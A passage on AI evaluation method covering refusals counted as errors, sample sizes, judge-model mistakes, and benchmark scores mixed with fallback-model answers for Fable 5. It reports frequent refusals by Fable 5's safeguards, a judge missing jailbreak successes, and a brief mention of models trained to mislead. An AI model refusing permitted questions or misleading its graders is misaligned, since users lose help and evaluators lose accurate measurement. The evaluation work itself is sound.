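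A model can score low on accuracy because it refuses questions, even if most of its answers are right. When Okonkwo and colleagues counted refusals as errors, Fable 5 scored 79.7% on MedQA, compared with 96.0% for GPT-5. Most of Fable 5's errors were refusals, and it scored 96.6% on the questions it answered. It gave about 36 wrong answers in 1,273 questions, compared with about 51 for GPT-5.

Even the 96.6% isn't fully comparable with GPT-5's result, because GPT-5 answered all the questions and Fable 5 answered only those its safeguards allowed. If the refused questions were easier or harder than average, the comparison would favour one of the models. A fair comparison uses only the questions both models answered and counts refusals separately. If it is known how harmful errors and omissions are, the scoring rule for abstention described earlier can combine their counts into one score.

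### How many questions the test needs

A small rise in wrong answers is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise from 10% to 11% and gives each version its own random sample of questions. The usual requirements are a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. They correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84. The number of questions per version is

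n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.11, this gives 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0979) / 0.0001, or about 14,700 questions per version. With 1,000 questions per version, the developer could reliably detect only a rise to about 14% or more. If a test of a few hundred questions finds no change in truthfulness, it could therefore still have changed by one or two points.

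The developer needs fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. Questions that both get right or both get wrong then drop out of the comparison, and only the disagreements matter. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video models, uses a standard approximation for this design. If d is the share of questions on which exactly one version is wrong, and δ is the difference to detect, solving it for the number of questions gives

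n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ².

The developer needs about 6,300 questions to detect a one-point rise if the two versions disagree on 8% of them, and about 3,900 if they disagree on 5%. Two versions of one model may well disagree this little. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that testing both models in a pair on the same questions reduced the number needed by a median factor of 2.15, which would reduce 14,700 questions to about 6,800.

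Asking each question several times also helps, because models don't always give the same answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 prompts with settings that should have produced identical replies, and 6.3% of the replies differed. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), asking each question ten times instead of once reduced the smallest difference the test could reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. But repetition can't make up for a narrow choice of questions, because the developer won't learn how the system handles questions about medicines by repeating the death cap question.

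### Mistakes by the judge

Most large tests use a language model to judge the answers, and these judges often mistake a convincing false answer for harmful help. If a separate system writes the false answers, its operator can prevent this mistake by marking them in the log before the judge scores them. If the model itself is trained to mislead, there is no such record, so specialists have to check a sample of its answers.

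A judge can also refuse to score an answer. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the judge declined to score 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly from successful attacks. A second judge found that 167 of the 240 were harmful. Counting the missing scores as safe answers would have understated the success rate of the main attack by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the defences.

It's also risky to use the same classifier as filter and judge, because it will miss the same things in both roles. Abdulkadir acknowledges this about his experiment, and his results suggest another problem. His filter replaced every answer that scored 0.5 or more with a stock refusal, yet the same classifier still counted 90% of the jailbreaks as successful. It read the prompt together with the reply, so the alarming prompt probably kept the score high even after the refusal had replaced the answer. If so, many of the jailbreaks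 it counted as successful had ended in refusals.

### Benchmark scores from two models

Independent testers of Claude Fable 5 had trouble telling which model they were testing. When its filter flagged a question, Opus 4.8 could answer instead, and the testers had to decide which model to attribute the result to. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how several of them handled this.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports frequent refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions, so the company ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the combination scored 93.18% and came second. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, which put Fable 5 in 94th place. About 40% of the correct answers in the combined score therefore came from Opus 4.8. On the company's overall index, the same change lowered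 the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so averaging over many subjects almost completely hid the problem.

Artificial Analysis (2026) also published combined scores, with fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. In the company's test of knowledge and hallucination, Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions. Fable 5 has the best score so far on that test, but the score includes both models' answers, so readers can't tell from it whether Fable 5 alone hallucinates more or less than the combination.

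Agents' Last Exam, which sets long practical tasks, separates Fable 5's results by whether Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5's safeguards intervened in about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over, though the two groups contained different tasks and the lower rate may partly reflect harder ones. The testing software recorded each switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed it.

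Later models have the same problem to a smaller degree. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with that help and would have scored 79.03%, or 16 fewer tasks, if those 23 had counted as failures.

The right way to score depends on what the tester wants to measure. Counting the fallback answers shows what a customer gets with fallback switched on, while counting refusals as failures shows what a customer gets without it. To learn whether safety tuning has changed the model's own accuracy, a tester has to leave out every answer from another model and compare versions on the remaining questions. Testers should also publish the fallback rate and the date, since the provider can change the filter at any time without changing the model's name.
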